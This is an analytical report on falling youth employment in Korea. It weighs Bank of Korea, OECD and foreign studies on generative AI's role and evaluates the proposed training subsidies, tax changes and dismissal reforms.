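Jeong's team blames universities, which it says still focus on accumulating knowledge while employers increasingly want expertise, experience and social skills. Firms in the capital region report worse staff shortages than firms elsewhere, so there may well be a mismatch. But universities taught much the same way in 2021, when youth employment was rising, so their teaching can't explain why the decline began.

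The results for physical AI also suggest that the choice of index matters. Occupations highly exposed to it have long been shrinking, and the team fears further losses in manufacturing, transport, hotels and restaurants. Many of the youth jobs that disappeared before 2026, according to the household survey, would therefore probably count as highly exposed on an index of physical AI.

### Fewer bookkeepers, more programmers

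The National Assembly Budget Office, which analyses public finances for Korea's parliament, compared young people's employment in November 2022 and the first half of 2025 in occupations highly exposed to generative AI. Employment fell sharply in accounting and bookkeeping, customer service, and writing, according to the Financial News editorial *Job Upheaval Triggered by AI, Flexibility Needed to Boost Market Resilience* (2026). It rose in computing, finance and insurance, and human resources and management. The office said there was still no clear evidence that AI directly caused job losses.

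An industry count can hide a split like this. Suppose a software firm has 100 young employees, of whom 70 are programmers and 30 work in accounts, customer support and technical writing. If it adds three young programmers and loses 12 of the others, an industry count shows a net loss of nine youth jobs in a highly exposed industry, and most readers would assume those were programming jobs.

This is probably not enough to explain why the Budget Office's findings differ from the Bank's. Oh and Han found that programming firms had 11.2% fewer young workers in July 2025 than three years earlier, just after the period in which the Budget Office found more young people in computing jobs. If 70% of those firms' young workers had computing jobs and that number had stayed the same, the number in other jobs would have had to fall by 37%.

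More likely, some young programmers now work for banks or carmakers, or freelance, so they would no longer appear under the programming industry in the pension records. Moves to carmakers and similar firms would also help explain why the less exposed industries kept nearly all their youth jobs. Different age limits may matter too. The editorial does not give the Budget Office's limit, but if the office followed the youth employment law and counted people up to 34, it included an age group whose employment has been rising.

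The split between clerks and professionals also began before ChatGPT. In *AIと韓国労働市場の変化* ("AI and changes in the Korean labour market"), Bang (2026), of the government-funded Korea Labor Institute, tracks the 20 occupations most exposed to generative AI. The figures below are shares of employment among workers of all ages.

| Occupation | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting and finance clerks | 2.94% | 2.50% |
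| Writers, translators and publishing professionals | 1.04% | 0.27% |
| Legal clerks | 0.19% | 0.06% |
| Legal professionals | 0.11% | 0.32% |
| IT systems and web professionals | 1.27% | 2.06% |

Generative AI was widely available for only the last year of this period. The fall in writing jobs is so steep that a change in how employers report occupations may explain part of it. But employment in accounting, writing and computing moved in the same direction as in the Budget Office's study, so some of what the office found may be an older trend continuing.

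### Why two sectors account for only half of the losses

The analysis of the July 2026 household survey found 191,362 fewer young people in work than a year earlier. Information and communications accounted for 74,517 of that decline, the largest fall since comparable data began in 2014, and professional, scientific and technical services accounted for 23,640. Together, the two industries made up 98,157, or 51.3%, of the decline. These figures are changes over the whole year, although Park describes them as jobs lost in July.

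The 51% is lower than the 94% mainly because the Bank's exposed group is much broader, probably half of all industries. A smaller reason is that the Bank's group accounted for only 81% of youth losses over roughly the year the 51% covers. Researchers don't agree on how large an exposed group should be. Jang, also of the Korea Labor Institute, puts 9.8% of Korean workers in jobs that generative AI could automate and 15.9% in jobs that it could augment, together only about a quarter of the workforce.

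A smaller share can still mean a more concentrated loss. To compare them, we can use the same calculation as for the 94%:

relative rate of loss = (98,157 ÷ 93,205) × (1 − s) ÷ s

Here s is the two sectors' share of young workers in July 2025, which the news reports don't give.

| Two sectors' share of young workers (s) | How many times faster they lost young workers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 |
| 15% | 6.0 |
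| 20% | 4.2 |

If exposed industries employ 53% to 71% of insured young workers, as estimated earlier, the Bank's 81% means they lost young workers at only two to four times the rate of other industries. The two sectors probably employ less than a fifth of young workers. If so, the survey shows a more concentrated loss over the latest year than the pension records do.

But the survey figures are noisy. According to Asia Business Daily, the two sectors' share of youth job losses was 65.6% in February and 33.1% in March, then stayed between 40% and 50% until July. Employers can't have changed whom they were hiring that fast. Sampling error and job gains and losses in the other sectors probably explain much of the movement.

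The newspaper also briefly mentions that youth employment in the two sectors had been rising steadily until recently. That is hard to reconcile with the Bank's pension count, in which programming, publishing and information services had all lost many of their young workers by July 2025.

Differences in coverage could explain part of the conflict, since a developer who goes freelance probably drops out of the pension count but stays in the survey. The two sectors also include telecommunications and research and development, which are not among the four industries the press named from the Bank's note. The pension records are the better source on company payrolls, but the survey gives a better picture of whether young people are working at all.

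If youth employment in these sectors did not start falling until 2025, AI is a more plausible cause than if the decline had begun in 2022. Even so, a fall after several years of growth may be partly a return to normal.

### Regressions on earlier data

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market in Korea* (2025) contains the most careful Korean statistical work. It uses employment insurance records from 2018 to 2023, which mostly cover full-time, permanent employees. Bang presented the same regressions in July 2026, so the two sources count as one piece of evidence.

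The researchers divided the workforce into 4,633 combinations of occupation and industry, such as accountants in shipbuilding. This deals with a problem in the Bank's method. If shipbuilding slumps, all its occupations suffer, but accountants elsewhere do not, so the researchers can separate an industry's troubles from an occupation's exposure to AI. They then estimated:

employment growth = a + b × AI exposure + effects of robots, software and routine work + other characteristics

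The coefficient b shows how much faster or slower employment grew in more exposed occupations. The researchers estimated it twice, using the patent-based index for older or "traditional" AI and a version of Felten's index for language models. The table gives the difference in growth for each additional 10 percentile points of exposure.

| Group and period | Traditional AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
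| All ages, 2018–2023 | −5.7% | +4.6% |
| Aged 39 and under, 2018–2023 | −6.1% | +4.5% |
| Aged 40 to 49, 2018–2023 | −3.1% | +4.5% |
| Aged 50 and over, 2018–2023 | −3.6% | +5.6% |
| All ages, 2015–2018 | −2.5% | +5.6% |

None of the 2018–2023 estimates for generative AI in the table is statistically significant. For traditional AI, the estimates for all ages and for younger workers are significant, but only at the 10% level. The OECD suggests that firms responded to traditional AI by hiring fewer people because dismissing staff is difficult in Korea. This explanation resembles the Bank's account of who loses out, but the OECD's findings concern a different technology and losses mainly in manufacturing.

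The evidence that younger workers suffered more is also weak. The estimates for younger workers and people over 50 differ by 2.5 points, less than the standard error of either. "Younger" here also means people up to 39, many of whom have worked for ten years or more.

The result for generative AI tells us little about the period since 2022, because the data end only 13 months after ChatGPT's release.

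The last row of the table also shows a problem with the method. As a placebo test, the researchers applied the same regression to 2015–2018, before generative AI could have affected jobs. They should have found no relationship, but the occupations that generative AI would later affect were already growing significantly faster than others. Bang warns that the method could therefore find growth, or no effect, even if generative AI was reducing employment.

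In regressions with the same controls, employment grew about 1.9% a year faster for each 10 percentile points of exposure in 2015–2018, and about 1.1% a year faster in 2018–2023. We would expect a slowdown like this if generative AI had begun to reduce demand, but it is well within the margin of error, and the pandemic fell in the second period.

The wage results suggest that employers still wanted people in these occupations. Pay grew about 2.5% more for each 10 percentile points of exposure to generative AI, a statistically significant difference. Among workers under 40, however, the relationship was close to zero. The Bank also found no clear effect on young people's wages.

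The OECD also found a significant fall between 2018 and 2023 in the number of people aged 20 to 39 with employment insurance. The population of that age fell by 6%, and the OECD suggests that much of the remaining decline may reflect a move into irregular work such as deliveries. That explanation doesn't fit the years after 2022 well. The household survey counts delivery riders as employed, so if young people had mainly moved into such work, the survey would show a smaller loss than the pension records, but the loss it shows is more than twice as large.

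### A different answer from regions

Comparing regions gives a less favourable picture. In *The Labor Market Impact of Digital Technologies*, Aum and Shin (2025) measured how exposed Korean regions were to a group of technologies including AI, big data and the internet of things (networked machines and sensors). They found significant losses among highly skilled workers and women, especially in services outside information technology, whereas earlier waves of computers and robots had mainly hurt low-skilled men in manufacturing.

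This appears to contradict the OECD, which found that employment grew faster in occupations exposed to generative AI, both for women and for highly skilled workers. A likely reason is that the studies cover different technologies. Aum and Shin combine AI with older digital systems, and the OECD's own results for women are negative for traditional AI and positive for generative AI.

The methods also measure different things. A regional comparison includes knock-on effects, such as an accountancy firm losing work because its clients have automated their invoicing. But an exposed region can differ from others in ways unrelated to technology. The OECD's regressions compare occupations with one another, so they miss any loss that affects all occupations equally.

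Aum and Shin's summary of their results doesn't separate young workers from old, so it isn't evidence for or against the 94% figure. They did find that employment of highly skilled people in IT services fell, which would fit the worsening position of young graduates. Vacancies for highly skilled people rose over the same period, and Aum and Shin infer that employers had begun to want newer skills. Jeong's team describes a similar mismatch.

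The main differences between the studies are in what they compare and when.

| Study | What it compares | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Korea, August 2026 | Industries, from pension records | 2022–2026 | 94% of youth losses in exposed industries |
| Bank of Korea, September 2026 | Occupations and regions | Three years from 2023 | Exposed jobs up, but down for people in their 20s |
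| Budget Office | Occupations | November 2022 to early 2025 | Youth jobs down in clerical work, up in professional work |
| Household survey analysis | Two sectors against the rest | July 2025 to July 2026 | 51% of youth losses in the two sectors |
| OECD and Bang | Occupations within industries | 2018–2023 | No clear effect of generative AI |
| Aum and Shin | Regions | Published 2025 | Losses among women and the highly skilled |

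The studies disagree more because they cover different periods than because they use different methods. The OECD's data end before the youth employment rate began its unbroken fall in 2024, and the Budget Office's data end before the record job losses in information and communications. Nobody has yet published an occupation-by-industry regression for 2024 to 2026, which would be the most useful comparison with the Bank's result.

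### What employers report

Researchers have also asked companies directly. In a Korea Labor Institute survey from late 2024, 95.5% of firms using AI said adopting it had not changed the number of workers in the team or department concerned. The institute received usable answers from 145 firms, so the other 4.5% is only six or seven companies. In an OECD survey of small and medium-sized Korean firms, 88% said generative AI had not affected how many staff they needed.

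One company the institute interviewed handles intellectual property disputes and uses AI to translate documents, search case law and draft legal texts. Its staff said AI could do about two of every ten tasks, and the team had stayed the same size. They expected to need fewer people for the same work in five or six years.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that firms using AI had already caused most of the unexplained youth losses. By the end of 2024, the exposed industries had lost roughly 75,000 more youth jobs than population decline would predict. That is about 1% of the roughly 8 million insured people who work in them. If firms using AI employed a third of those people and accounted for all of those extra losses, they would have cut about 3% of their staff. In teams of ten, more than one team in four would have lost somebody, far more than the 4.5% of firms that reported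 a change.

There are two possible ways to reconcile this with the Bank of Korea's finding. Managers who don't replace a junior employee may not attribute that decision to AI. Or firms may have stopped hiring because of what they expect AI to do later, in which case the losses would not be limited to firms that already use it. Jang writes in *The Lee Jae-myung Administration's Artificial Intelligence Promotion Policy* that Korean companies are reducing recruitment in anticipation of better AI.

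Either idea is hard to test while estimates of AI use differ so much. In *South Korea's manufacturing focus may limit AI productivity gains, report says*, Yoo (2026) reports that the Budget Office puts adoption at 6% in 2025 and expects it to reach 50% within a decade. Jang cites 28% for firms with ten or more employees, the highest rate in the OECD. Yet the OECD's report on Korea describes adoption there as low by international standards, partly because only 31% of small and medium-sized firms use generative AI, compared with 51% in Germany.

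## Do other countries show the same pattern?

Other countries partly show the same pattern. In the United States and France, employers have hired fewer young people for work exposed to AI, and the euro area's information and communication technology (ICT) sector has lost nearly a fifth of its young workers. Canadian evidence is mixed. Economists disagree about the cause much as they do in Korea, but American researchers have data that the Bank of Korea has not used, which record each worker's age, occupation and employer since before the pandemic.

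### A 19% gap on American payrolls

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. Their main sample keeps only firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. A second sample goes back to January 2018. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a large language model could do, then split them into five groups.

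Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

Young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

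The same formula gives a shortfall of about 15% for Korea, using the earlier rough estimates that exposed industries lost about 16% of their youth jobs and other industries about 1.5%. The shortfall could be anywhere from 9% to 18% because it is uncertain how many young people each group employed in 2022.

However, the Korean count also includes people aged 26 to 30, among whom the American gap is much smaller. But Koreans start work later, so many 27-year-olds in Korea are at the same career stage as 23-year-olds in the United States.

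The Bank of Korea's 94% figure has no useful American equivalent. The two most exposed groups of occupations employed 57% of young American workers in November 2022, and job losses in those groups lowered total youth employment by about 6%. Growth in other occupations offset most of that, leaving a net fall of 1.9%. Exposed occupations therefore account for more than 300% of the net American loss when their share is calculated the Korean way.

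### Comparing workers within a firm

Counting jobs by industry can't separate the effect of a job's exposure to AI from the effect of how well the employer is doing. Suppose a game studio shrinks by 30% after losing its investors, while a supermarket grows by 10%. Neither uses AI, and each treats all its young staff alike, whatever their jobs. The count would still show young people losing jobs in the more exposed industry.

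| Young employees | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studio, exposed jobs | 80 | 56 | −30% |
| Studio, other jobs | 20 | 14 | −30% |
| Supermarket, exposed jobs | 20 | 22 | +10% |
| Supermarket, other jobs | 80 | 88 | +10% |
| Both firms, exposed jobs | 100 | 78 | −22% |
| Both firms, other jobs | 100 | 102 | +2% |

The totals suggest that exposure costs young people their jobs, although it made no difference at either firm.

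Brynjolfsson and colleagues remove this problem with a regression that, for each age group, splits employment into three parts:

expected employment = firm's effect that month × exposure group's usual size in that firm × exposure group's effect that month

The first part accounts for anything that affects all of a firm's young staff equally, such as higher interest rates, lost customers or too much hiring in 2021. Any effect of exposure has to appear in the third part, which would show no gap for the studio and the supermarket.

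This method addresses the objection that exposed industries simply had a bad few years. It can't rule out every other explanation, because a firm may have over-hired programmers in particular or had only its office staff work from home.

The within-firm results are weaker than the headline result. They suggest job losses among people aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups, but the precision of these estimates varies between samples. For older workers, the estimates are close to zero. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues emphasised a within-firm estimate of 16%. They have since improved how they match job titles to occupations, which changed the within-firm estimates more than the simple comparison. They now emphasise an estimate of 19%, which does not adjust for firms.

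### Testing the rival explanations

The American study also tests several of the alternative explanations that the Bank of Korea lists. The table compares people aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using the sample that begins in 2018.

| Occupational differences taken into account | Relative change in employment |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8% |
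| Remote work | −15.2% |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1% |
| All three | −8.0% |

Interest rates explain almost none of the pattern in the ADP records, and remote work explains little of it. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, use online career profiles and job adverts and attribute weak early-career hiring to remote work rather than AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP records, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come from differences between the data sets.

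It is harder to decide whether to adjust for education. Doing so halves the estimate from 18% to 9%, and adjusting for all three factors leaves 8%, which is no longer statistically significant. If a degree mostly indicates the kind of textbook knowledge that AI can replace, then adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect, and 18% is the better figure. The 9% figure is better if graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic.

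Korean graduates' higher unemployment can be read either way, but the American results are also a reason not to treat it as a sign of AI. In American occupations where most workers have degrees, youth employment fell about as much in jobs more exposed to AI as in less exposed ones. The gap between more and less exposed jobs is clearer in occupations with few graduates, such as receptionists and office clerks.

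Over-hiring was the strongest alternative explanation for Korea, but it explains the US result less well. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations barely changes that result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ran the check on earlier trends that Oh and Han don't mention. Youth employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose to about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020. It was back at that level by November 2022, where a correction for over-hiring should have stopped, but it has since fallen about another 17 points.

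That is good evidence against over-hiring in America, but it doesn't apply to Korea, where nobody has published the same series. The mid-2020 peak also came when lockdowns had closed restaurants and shops, so it partly reflects a collapse in less exposed jobs.

The clearest support for the Bank of Korea's finding comes from comparing occupations where AI automates work with those where it augments work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues classify occupations with the Anthropic Economic Index and include both measures, along with total AI use, in one regression. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations with one standard deviation more automation. The effect shrinks with age and is close to zero for people over 50. Augmentation had no significant effect on employment growth among the young and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers in their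 40s. The Bank reported a similar contrast between industries.

However, ADP's clients are not a representative sample of American employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 13% in the ADP records but only 2% in the Census Bureau's large household survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services (23% and 21%), but they differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the more exposed occupations. Hospitals and schools are also in the Bank of Korea's exposed group, and they did not lose young workers in the first three years of its count.

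### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

The timing problem in Korea's monthly employment figures also appears in American job adverts. Iscenko and Millet (2026) find that adverts for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and then dropped sharply. They argue that the fall in employment from November 2022 was a delayed result of that hiring freeze, because firms did not replace people who left.

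The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a measure of exposure that draws on actual AI use. Its economists compared job adverts for more and less exposed occupations in every quarter from 2018 to 2025. The gap between the two groups opened before ChatGPT's release, showed no clear break in trend afterwards and stopped growing after 2023. They conclude that AI may be contributing to the hiring slowdown but is not its main cause.

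The gap in employment can keep widening while the gap in job adverts is stable, because after a single lasting cut in hiring, the number of young workers keeps falling for years, though at a slowing pace. Every year, at least a quarter of people aged 22 to 25 turn 26 and leave the age group, and others leave their jobs.

By a rough estimate, the 2022 freeze could explain between a quarter and three quarters of the latest widening in the employment gap, which grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. A one-time cut in 2022 would have widened the gap to about 18% if young workers left the group only by ageing out of it, or to about 16% if half of them left each year. The remaining increase suggests that hiring conditions for exposed young workers kept getting worse, though the margin is small.

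The New York Fed also found that, within highly exposed occupations, adverts for junior and senior posts moved broadly in parallel. This result is harder to reconcile with the theory that AI replaces juniors.

An equal cut in junior and senior hiring could still produce a large gap between age groups, because employers must keep replacing workers in their early twenties, while most workers over 50 stay in their jobs. The Korean figures are affected in the same way, because workers leave the youth group when they turn 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that employment among exposed young workers fell more than this turnover would predict. They add that the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree, where people start work at similar ages regardless of how exposed the job is to AI.

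### How much is just a weak job market?

The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) estimates how much AI contributed to the weaker job market for young Americans. The employment rate of Americans aged 18 to 24 fell by 2.2 percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025. The paper relates household survey data to five factors that vary by state and month. A general drop in job openings explains the most. Rising demand for AI-related jobs accounts for about 45% of the fall in the employment rate and a third of the rise in unemployment.

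The AI factor counts job adverts that ask for AI skills, so it rises when a firm recruits a machine-learning engineer. The 45% is therefore not the share of jobs lost to automation. The St. Louis economists argue that demand for AI skills raises the requirements for beginners.

The model also fits recent graduates poorly. Their employment rate fell by 3.2 points, but the model's five factors together predict a fall of only about 1.1 points. One reason is that, in the model, the contraction of manufacturing raises their employment rate by 2.2 points, which is hard to believe as cause and effect.

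In the euro area, Chaloupka and Dias da Silva (2026), in *Youth employment amidst cooling labour demand*, ask whether youth employment is weaker than the economy would predict. Their analysis for the European Central Bank uses a version of Okun's law, the historical link between output and jobs:

employment growth = a + b × GDP growth + c × last quarter's GDP growth + d × last quarter's employment growth + residual

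A negative residual means employment is growing more slowly than usual for that level of economic growth. For people aged 15 to 24, the residual was strongly positive in 2022 and 2023 and has been slightly negative since late 2024. Chaloupka and Dias da Silva see this as broadly normal after a hiring boom.

ICT is the exception, with European youth employment in the sector falling by 18.6% in the three years to early 2026, well beyond what its output would predict. Youth employment fell by 5.3% in professional services and 3.1% in finance. Europe's youth labour force grew slightly over the period, so a shrinking generation doesn't explain these losses. In Korea, youth employment in programming, publishing and information services fell by 7.6 to 22.4 percentage points more than the youth population did, and in professional services by 2.6 points more. On that basis Europe and Korea look alike,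 although the Korean figures cover four years and people up to 29.

Chaloupka and Dias da Silva say existing evidence does not allow them to attribute the pattern to generative AI or remote work.

### France and Canada

In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, according to *Generative AI* by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. The number of contracts ending has also fallen. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

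This last result covers staff of all ages, so it may not conflict with Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that American firms that adopted AI cut junior jobs. If young people were 15% of a firm's staff and their number fell by 9%, total headcount would drop by only about 1.4%, which is easy to miss. The French data also don't rule out remote work as a rival explanation. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations, and notes that jobs that are easier to do from home are also easier to automate.

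Canada offers the most evidence against AI as the cause of youth job losses. A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI is responsible for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Another of the agency's studies, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed jobs were to AI. Growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, and weaker for people without a bachelor's degree, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. In Korea, by contrast, it is graduates who have lost ground.

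*The Weakest Link*, from the Canadian economic research centre CSLS, finds that the youth job market has deteriorated more than the business cycle can explain, particularly for teenagers since mid-2024. Few teenagers do office work that AI could take over, so something else must be hurting them.

The Bank of Canada finds a link between AI exposure and job-finding rates. According to The Logic, it estimates that the gap in these rates between the least and most exposed workers widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, with almost no difference in how often the two groups lost or left jobs. The bank calls these results only signals. Because the baseline ends in 2019, the widening includes any change that happened during the pandemic.

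### Which parts of the pattern are Korean?

| Study | Outcome | Ages | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Korea, August 2026 | Insured jobs | 15–29 | Less exposed industries | Shortfall of roughly 15% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payroll jobs | 22–25 | Less exposed occupations | Shortfall of 19% |
| New York Fed | Job adverts | Junior and senior posts | Less exposed occupations | Fall began before ChatGPT |
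| St. Louis Fed | Employment rate | 18–24 | Other states and months | Fewer openings matter most, then AI-related demand |
| Chaloupka and Dias da Silva | Employment | 15–24 | Level that output predicts | Near normal, except in ICT |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | Permanent hires | 21–29 | Less exposed occupations | Larger fall in exposed work |
| Mehdi and Frenette | Employment | 15–29 and older | Less exposed occupations | Growth at all levels of exposure |

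Korea's total loss of youth jobs is unusually large because its population is ageing. In the United States, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds barely fell because their employment grew in less exposed occupations. In Korea, where the young population shrank by 9%, youth employment in less exposed industries only held steady.

The pattern can occur without costly dismissal. American employers can dismiss most staff easily, yet they reduced young people's jobs by hiring less, and their young workers left less often than before. Hiring and departures also both fell in France, where permanent staff have much stronger protection. Dismissal costs may still make the Korean losses worse, but the Bank's employment trends team would need to explain why the United States looks so similar without them.

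The rise in young people leaving exposed industries seems specific to Korea. The only American evidence pointing the same way is a Californian study, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, that found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

In the exposed American occupations, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 grew about 10%, as it would if employers increasingly preferred experienced workers. But Korea's gains among people in their 50s are probably due more to a large generation reaching that age while staying in its jobs.

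Fast AI adoption is a less convincing example of how Korea differs from other countries. About half of workers in both Korea and the United States use AI at work, and Korean firms may even be behind in adoption. Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France in early 2026 and found that two thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI. The highest Korean estimate is 28%, which covers firms with ten or more employees and includes AI of any kind.

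## What does the Bank of Korea propose, and would it help?

Oh's team wants the government to help pay for training and mentoring young staff, rather than paying for each young person a firm hires. That would probably be worthwhile even if AI were a minor cause of the job losses, because firms have reasons to train too few beginners whatever technology they use. The Bank's employment trends team instead proposes making it cheaper for firms to replace workers. The government has followed neither team closely. Ten days after the August note, it raised its main payment for a young hire from 7.2 million won to as much as 18 million (about $13,000) over two years.

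### Training, mentoring and new junior jobs

According to 홍, the August note recommends that the government support firms that redesign junior work so that young people gain experience while using AI. For example, a consulting firm might stop asking its juniors to format tables and instead have them check the AI's figures and attend the meeting where a senior presents them. The note does not propose saving the old entry-level jobs.

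The team also proposes replacing general courses in using AI with training that combines real work and guidance from skilled colleagues, because it theorizes that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than experience.

To pay for this, Oh proposed a "career development subsidy" in comments to Asia Business Daily. It would cover specialist training and mentoring inside companies. The newspaper doesn't give an amount or say who would qualify, so nobody can yet estimate the cost.

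### Why firms train too few juniors

The case for public money is that rivals can hire the juniors a firm has trained. Suppose that a trained worker earns any employer 12 million won a year more than they cost, for three years, and that three in ten juniors leave for a rival as soon as their training year ends.

| Million won per junior | Before AI | After AI takes over routine work |
|---|---|---|
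| Pay and mentor's time in the training year | 45 | 45 |
| Value of the junior's work that year | 25 | 15 |
| Net cost of training | 20 | 30 |
| Later gain to whoever employs them | 36 | 36 |
| Gain to all employers together | +16 | +6 |
| Expected gain to the firm that trains | +5.2 | −4.8 |

Before AI, the firm trains juniors even though some of them leave. After AI, it expects to lose money on each junior and stops training them, although employers as a group would still gain from the training. A subsidy of 5 million won would be enough to change the firm's decision. AI could also have the opposite effect by making trained workers more valuable, which would raise the 36 million.

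The economist Gary Becker pointed out in the 1960s that juniors can pay for their own general training by accepting low wages while they learn. Young Koreans have little room to do this. The 2026 minimum wage is 10,320 won an hour, or about 2.16 million a month for full-time work. Mun notes that employers can pay 10% less than this only for the first three months of a contract lasting at least a year. *청년 일자리에 43조 투입...공공 절반은 한시직·민간은 보조금 유인* (김, 2026) reports that people in their 20s at small and medium-sized firms earn 2.3 million won a month on average. That is only about 7% above the full-time minimum.

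They also leave quickly. Mun reports that a first job lasts about 18 months on average, while the firm in the example would need two and a half years after the training year to recover its 30 million won. But the average includes temporary contracts and jobs with no training, so workers trained by their firms probably stay longer.

A hiring subsidy of 5 million won would persuade the firm in the example just as well, but it would also pay for jobs that teach nothing. A training subsidy avoids this only if officials can tell training from ordinary work, and Korea has had trouble with that before. Mun writes that critics have long accused companies of using students on field placements as cheap labour. The rules now require job-related teaching to take up at least 10% of a university student's placement hours.

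### Tax breaks for technology

Oh's last proposal, for the longer term, is to make the tax system neutral between technology and people. He told Asia Business Daily that Korea gives many tax benefits for investment in technology, and questioned whether it should encourage automation that replaces workers without making firms much more productive.

Suppose a firm can spend 100 million won on software that saves it 95 million, or on training that brings in 105 million. Training is the better investment. But a 15% tax credit on the software would turn its loss of 5 million into a gain of 10 million, so the firm would buy the software.

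The principle is sound whatever caused the youth job losses, but it may do little to reduce them. Companies pay for much of their generative AI by subscription, which an investment credit may not cover. Wages and training costs also have a tax advantage, since firms can normally deduct them at once but deduct equipment costs over several years. Oh raised the question of balance but did not estimate how far it favours technology.

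### Making workers cheaper to replace

The October note mainly proposes lowering the cost of replacing workers, partly by making dismissal easier. The head of the employment trends team told 홍 that this could increase total demand for regular workers, and so help young people without harming other age groups. Managers are more willing to hire an unproven graduate if they can dismiss one who does badly.

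Easier dismissal also means more dismissals, so total employment could rise or fall. The closest Korean evidence comes from a law that raised the retirement age to at least 60. Mun cites a 2020 study by the Korea Development Institute, a government think tank, which found that for every ten people in private firms who stood to benefit, employment of people aged 55 to 60 rose by six and youth employment fell by two. If the effect ran equally in reverse, three older workers would lose their jobs for each young person who gained one. That makes it doubtful that other age groups would escape harm. However, dismissal rules may work differently from retirement rules, and another study cited by Mun found no significant effect.

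Unions, by contrast, want the retirement age raised to 65, to close the gap between a worker's last pay cheque and first pension payment. Mun writes that resistance from young people had stalled the legislation. But Asia Business Daily reports that the government said in August it would promote a later retirement age.

Mun, a labour-law scholar, prefers to change how firms pay people. Korean wages tend to rise with years of service, so a firm that keeps a 55-year-old has less money to hire a beginner. Basing pay on the job instead would reduce the cost of keeping older workers without weakening anyone's protection. Mun also lists sector-wide bargaining and shorter working hours among the ideas under review. 이데일리 reports calls to narrow pay gaps and make it easier to move out of small firms, whose workers' experience large companies tend to disregard.

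The October remedy could also undermine the August one. Jun reports that the Bank wants young people to be able to change jobs more easily. But if half the juniors in the example left after training, instead of three in ten, the firm would expect to lose 12 million won on each and would need a much larger subsidy. Easy dismissal does not prevent the problem either, since young Americans' job prospects in exposed occupations have worsened too.

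The October note also has proposals that do not depend on dismissal. It recommends that chip-makers buy more from Korean professional service firms, so that the chip-makers' growth creates regular jobs elsewhere, and it recommends closer links between education and industry.

### What the government already pays for

Korea subsidised young workers long before generative AI. Mun describes these programmes as they stood before the August changes:

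| Programme | What it pays or requires |
|---|---|
| Youth Job Leap Incentive | Up to 7.2 million won to a small firm that hires someone unemployed for over four months, and up to 4.8 million to a worker who stays at least 18 months |
| Work-study apprenticeships | Direct training costs and an allowance of 200,000 won a month |
| Work experience programme | 400,000 won a week to participants, plus the host's administrative and mentoring costs |
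| Job-search allowance | 600,000 won a month for up to six months |
| Public-sector quota | Young recruits equal to at least 3% of regular staff each year, until the end of 2026 |

Two of these already pay for training or mentoring, so Oh's subsidy would expand existing support. The hiring incentive also has a predecessor, which paid up to 27 million won per young hire and had a budget of 1.2 trillion won for 2021, according to Kim's *27 Million KRW for Companies Hiring One Young Full-Time Employee*. Youth employment rose strongly that year, but the economy was also recovering from the pandemic, so the timing is weak evidence that the subsidy worked.

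The usual objection to such schemes is deadweight, meaning payments for jobs that would have existed anyway. The cost of each additional job is:

cost per additional job = payment per hire ÷ share of hires that would not otherwise have happened

An 18 million won payment costs the government 36 million won per additional job if half the hires would not have happened without it, and 90 million if only a fifth would not have. A person in their 20s at a small firm earns about 55 million won over two years, so the government would spend more on each additional job than the job pays if fewer than about a third of the hires were additional. 김 reports that critics raised the problem of paying for hires that firms would have made anyway while officials were still preparing the August plan, but gives no estimate of how many hires that would be. In *Policies to increase youth employment in Korea*,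 the OECD recommends less direct job creation and more job placement and training, which is closer to Oh's position.

### The 2026 plans

In April, before the August note, officials announced a "Youth New Deal" for about 100,000 people, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea unveils 'Youth New Deal' to tackle youth unemployment*. They named AI and the preference for experienced workers among the causes of youth unemployment. The largest part of the plan was hiring incentives and financial support for 44,000 people. Another 23,000 places were for work experience and 19,000 for training.

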